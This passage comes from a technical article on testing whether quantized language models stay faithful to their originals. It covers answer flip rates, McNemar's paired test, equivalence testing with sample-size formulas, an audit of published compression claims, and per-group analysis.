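A model quantized after training is a copy of the original, so it should agree with the original much more closely than a retrained network would. Retraining churn is therefore the wrong baseline for it. If the quantized model disagrees with the original on 10% of images, users who rely on the original's answers aren't helped by knowing that retraining would have changed 15%. The opposite mistake is to attribute all the differences between two separately trained sets of networks to compression, as the float16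 results of Hooker and colleagues showed.

An evaluator can also remove the noise by fixing the order of additions. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, which develops the serving software SGLang, reports that SGLang's mode for this is 34% slower on average. If the original model gives identical answers every time, any flip in the quantized version comes from quantization or the software that runs it. Some flips will still come from near-ties that any change in arithmetic could have tipped, so a control run with the noise left in still helps in judging how serious the number of flips is.

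### Testing for a loss of accuracy

Even if the control rules out the machine as the main cause, the evaluator still has to decide whether 60 new errors and 55 corrections reflect a real loss of accuracy or just the choice of test questions.

The original and compressed models answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many hard ones, both scores fall, and this shared drop cancels in the difference. The usual formula for comparing two percentages ignores this cancellation because it assumes separate samples. For accuracies of 70.0% and 69.5% on 1,000 questions, it gives a standard error of 2.05 points for the difference.

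To account for this, we score each question −1 if only the original is right, +1 if only the compressed model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the net accuracy change, −0.005. The average squared score is the flip rate, 0.115, because every flip contributes 1. The variance is therefore 0.115 − 0.005², and the standard error is about √(0.115/1,000), or 1.07 percentage points. The formula for separate samples overstates the standard error by almost a factor of two, which can hide real damage.

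The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. If the two models are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to be a new error or a correction. The number of new errors, *b*, then behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin, where *c* is the number of corrections. The expected number is (*b* + *c*)/2, with a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*)/2. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives

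(*b* − (*b* + *c*)/2) / (√(*b* + *c*)/2) = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

McNemar's statistic is the square of this, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). It leaves out the 885 questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. In the example, the statistic is 25/115, or 0.22, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact version that looks only for losses. It calculates the probability of getting at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses:

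*p* = P(at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin)

The probability of at least 60 heads in 115 tosses is 0.35, so the example gives almost no evidence of a loss. To reach the 5% significance level, at least 67 of the 115 flips would have to be new errors, a 1.9-point drop in accuracy.

Larger tests can detect much smaller losses. When Kübler and colleagues stored Llama-3.1-8B's key-value cache in 8 bits and ran its attention calculations at the same precision, its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. The compressed model made 1,241 new errors and corrected 1,042 old ones, which gives a *p* of 0.000017. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have raised the standard error from 0.19 to 0.44 points and *p* to about 0.04.

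They also report a significant drop of 0.29 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama with the same change, but this is weaker evidence than they suggest. The *p*-value was 0.025, and the study made 17 comparisons. If none of the models had got worse, the chance of at least one *p*-value that low would have been roughly one in three. The 0.79-point result would remain significant after any reasonable correction for the number of comparisons.

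Since only flips affect the test, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions with some randomness turned on, and 5,604 questions got the same score every time. Dropping these kept 86% of the flips in the 4-bit version and 89% of those in the version with the 8-bit cache. (The paper's count of the remaining questions, 6,807, is higher than the subtraction allows, but the shortened test is still little more than half as long.)

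This saves time when an engineer has many versions to screen, but the shortened test exaggerates both the flip rate and the accuracy loss, so its figures don't apply to the full test. It also leaves out questions that the original model reliably gets right. New errors on those questions are rare, but they may surprise users the most.

Counting repeated runs as independent evidence can make a difference look more significant than it is. If an evaluator ran the 1,000 questions 100 times, got the same results each time, and counted every run separately, the totals would be 6,000 new errors and 5,500 corrections, and *p* would fall from 0.35 to about two in a million. Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs for each question. They then swap the two models' averages at random, question by question, and count how often this gives a loss at least as large as the real one. The method also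 works for scores other than right or wrong, such as the overlap between two texts.

### Whether flips have a baseline

Kübler and colleagues argue that evaluators should use this accuracy test instead of the flip rate. The test starts from the assumption that accuracy is unchanged, which means new errors and corrections are equally likely. There is no equally clear assumption about how many flips to expect, because even a rerun produces some, so a fixed threshold for the flip rate can mislead. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, while the version with the 8-bit cache flipped 9.0% and lost accuracy.

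However, the accuracy test can't detect balanced changes, no matter how many there are. The 8-bit version that lost no accuracy had 1,095 new errors and 1,106 corrections, and its *p* was 0.60. The test also found no significant difference in Singh's example with 34 flips in each direction. Those results are correct for a test of accuracy, but they don't help someone who needs the compressed model to give the same answers as the original.

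The control runs also supply the baseline that Kübler and colleagues consider missing. No control run flipped more than 2.8% of answers, so 8.7% is far more than a change of machine would explain. An evaluator can also apply McNemar's test to the flips themselves. Suppose the compressed model flips 115 of the original's answers, a control run flips 25, and 15 questions are in both groups. Then 100 questions flipped only under compression and 10 only in the control. If compression were no more disruptive than a change of machine, these two counts should be about equal.

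### Showing that two models are equally accurate

A *p* of 0.35 doesn't show that the compressed model is as accurate as the original. A test with ten questions would almost never find a significant difference, even for a badly damaged model. To show equivalence, the evaluator has to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

Singh uses a standard method called two one-sided tests. Before running the evaluation, the evaluator sets an equivalence limit, such as 2 points of accuracy. One test checks whether the data rule out a loss of 2 points or more, and the other a gain of 2 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the models' accuracies are equivalent within 2 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the accuracy change lies between −2 and +2, because such an interval leaves 5% on each side.

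In the example, the interval is −0.5 ± 1.645 × 1.07, or about −2.3 to +1.3 points. It includes zero, so the data don't show damage, but it extends below the −2 limit, so they don't show equivalence either. The evaluator can't raise the limit to 2.5 points after seeing this result and then claim equivalence, because the limit has to reflect how much loss would matter.

The same calculation for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B in Kübler and colleagues' study shows that a loss can be both real and within the limit:

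| Compressed version | Questions | New errors | Corrections | Net change (points) | 90% interval (points) | Loss detected? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The running example | 1,000 | 60 | 55 | −0.50 | −2.26 to +1.26 | No | No |
| 8-bit floating point | 25,282 | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | −0.26 to +0.35 | No | Yes |
| 8-bit cache | 25,282 | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | −1.10 to −0.48 | Yes | Yes |
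| 4-bit weights | 25,282 | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | −2.10 to −1.36 | Yes | No |

These intervals cover only the variation from the choice of test questions, and they apply to one compressed file. To make a claim about a quantization method, an engineer also has to try several calibration samples. In Singh's experiment, the choice of calibration sample changed MMLU accuracy more than the choice of questions did.

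### How many questions an equivalence test needs

With *N* questions and a flip rate of *f*, the standard error is about √(*f*/*N*) if the models are equally accurate. For the interval to stay within the limit *m* reliably, *m* has to be several times the standard error. Singh sets it at 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. The first number is half the width of the 90% interval, and the second leaves room for chance, since a normally distributed estimate has an 80% probability of falling below 0.842 standard errors. Solving for *N* gives

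*N* = *f* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / *m*)²

For a flip rate of 11.5% and a limit of 2 points, this gives 1,778 questions.

Singh says that 1,778 questions give an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, but the chance is only 60%. The test fails if the estimate is too low or too high, and each happens 20% of the time. To get an 80% chance, replace 0.842 with 1.282, which gives about 2,460 questions, 39% more. The 80% figure is correct for 1,778 questions if the test only has to rule out a loss of 2 points, not a gain, which is often the case with compression.

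With 1,000 questions, two equally accurate models with this flip rate would pass the full equivalence test only about 17% of the time. If the compressed model is slightly less accurate, the test needs more questions because the true loss is closer to the limit. A true loss of 0.5 points raises the number needed to about 3,160.

The flip rate determines how many questions are needed, because every flip adds noise to the difference in accuracy, whichever way it goes. A benchmark's difficulty matters only if it affects the flip rate. In the public records that Singh collected, the typical flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By his formula, a 2-point limit requires 2,164 questions from MMLU but only 749 from GPQA, even though models score lower on GPQA. Treating the two accuracies as independent would raise the MMLU figure to 7,727.

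The limit affects the number of questions needed even more. Halving it quadruples that number, so a limit of 1 point on MMLU requires 8,656 questions. Most published tests have too few questions to give a clear result. In about 70% of the older comparisons Singh collected and 78% of the newer ones, the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

### What published claims report

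Singh also examined how developers support claims such as "negligible degradation". He collected 17 claims from papers on compression methods, descriptions released with models, and software vendors' documentation. He excluded one because the recorded quotation didn't appear in its source.

None of the remaining 16 sources declared an equivalence limit in advance. Ten described the difference only in words, and six gave a number they had measured afterwards. None released question-by-question results for the tests its claim relied on, although three did for other tests. Without those results, outsiders can't count the flips or run a paired test.

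Singh could not judge whether five of the sources used long enough tests, because they reported too little. Ten of the other 11 had enough questions for a 2-point limit by his formula. The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions and needed 2,010. These results are uncertain because no source reported a flip rate, so Singh had to estimate one from similar models. The correction above would raise every requirement by 39%, so more of the sources might fall short.

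The audit therefore gives stronger evidence of poor reporting than of tests that were too short. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to describe the whole field. He also discloses that his count of tests that were too short went from one to five, then to four and back to one, as he revised how to apply his rules.

He proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent should do five things:

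1. Declare the equivalence limit in advance.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that limit.
3. Report the flip rate beside the net accuracy change.
4. State how many questions the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the result for every question.

The fifth step takes only a few megabytes of storage for a few thousand questions, and it lets other people check the other steps. But the list doesn't include a control run, so readers can't tell how much of the flip rate is noise. It also sets a limit only for accuracy, so a developer who promises the same answers after compression should set a separate limit for the flip rate. In the example, the data support a claim that fewer than about 13.5% of answers flip, but not that fewer than 10% do.

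### Applying the tests to classes and groups

The same tests work for a single class or group, and they can find damage that doesn't show in the total. In the earlier example, the 100 questions about rare diseases had 30 new errors and 5 corrections. The exact test gives a *p* of about 0.00001 for those questions, compared with 0.35 for all 1,000.

Most groups have far fewer flips. If a group has *k* flips and all of them are new errors, *p* is 1/2^*k*, so a group with four flips cannot reach the 5% level. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, a group with nine flips reaches significance only if all nine are new errors. For a single comparison, Cormier and colleagues calculate that at least 9 of 10 flips must go one way to reach the 5% level, compared with 59 of 100 and 527 of 1,000.

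Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine results from several tests, which also work for groups of questions. The pooled test adds up all the flips and works best when every group loses a little. Fisher's method combines the groups' *p*-values but assumes the groups are independent, so no question can belong to two of them. The "max drop" test works best when compression harms only one group. It calculates (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) for each group and takes the largest value. It then sets the direction of every flip by a simulated coin toss, repeats this many times, and counts how often the largest simulated value is at least as high as the real one. This procedure already accounts for the number of groups.

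In Kübler and colleagues' results, these methods disagree about Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights. The pooled *p* was 0.21, but the max drop test gave 0.014, mainly because GPQA had 17 new errors and only 4 corrections. The study included so many comparisons that this result isn't proof of damage, but it is a reason to test the model on more science questions.

Showing that no group has lost much is harder. The sample-size formula applies to each group separately, so ruling out a 2-point loss at a flip rate of 11.5% takes 1,778 questions per group. With 100 questions per group, an evaluator can reliably rule out only losses of more than about 8 points. If each of 20 unharmed groups has an independent 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is about 1%. An evaluator who can't collect enough questions should report each group's interval and not call the group unaffected.

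When labelling is the main expense, Cormier and colleagues suggest looking for losses by running both models on many unlabelled inputs and labelling only those on which they disagree, since the rest can't affect McNemar's test. If the models disagree on 5% of inputs from a small group, 2,000 unlabelled inputs would leave about 100 to label.
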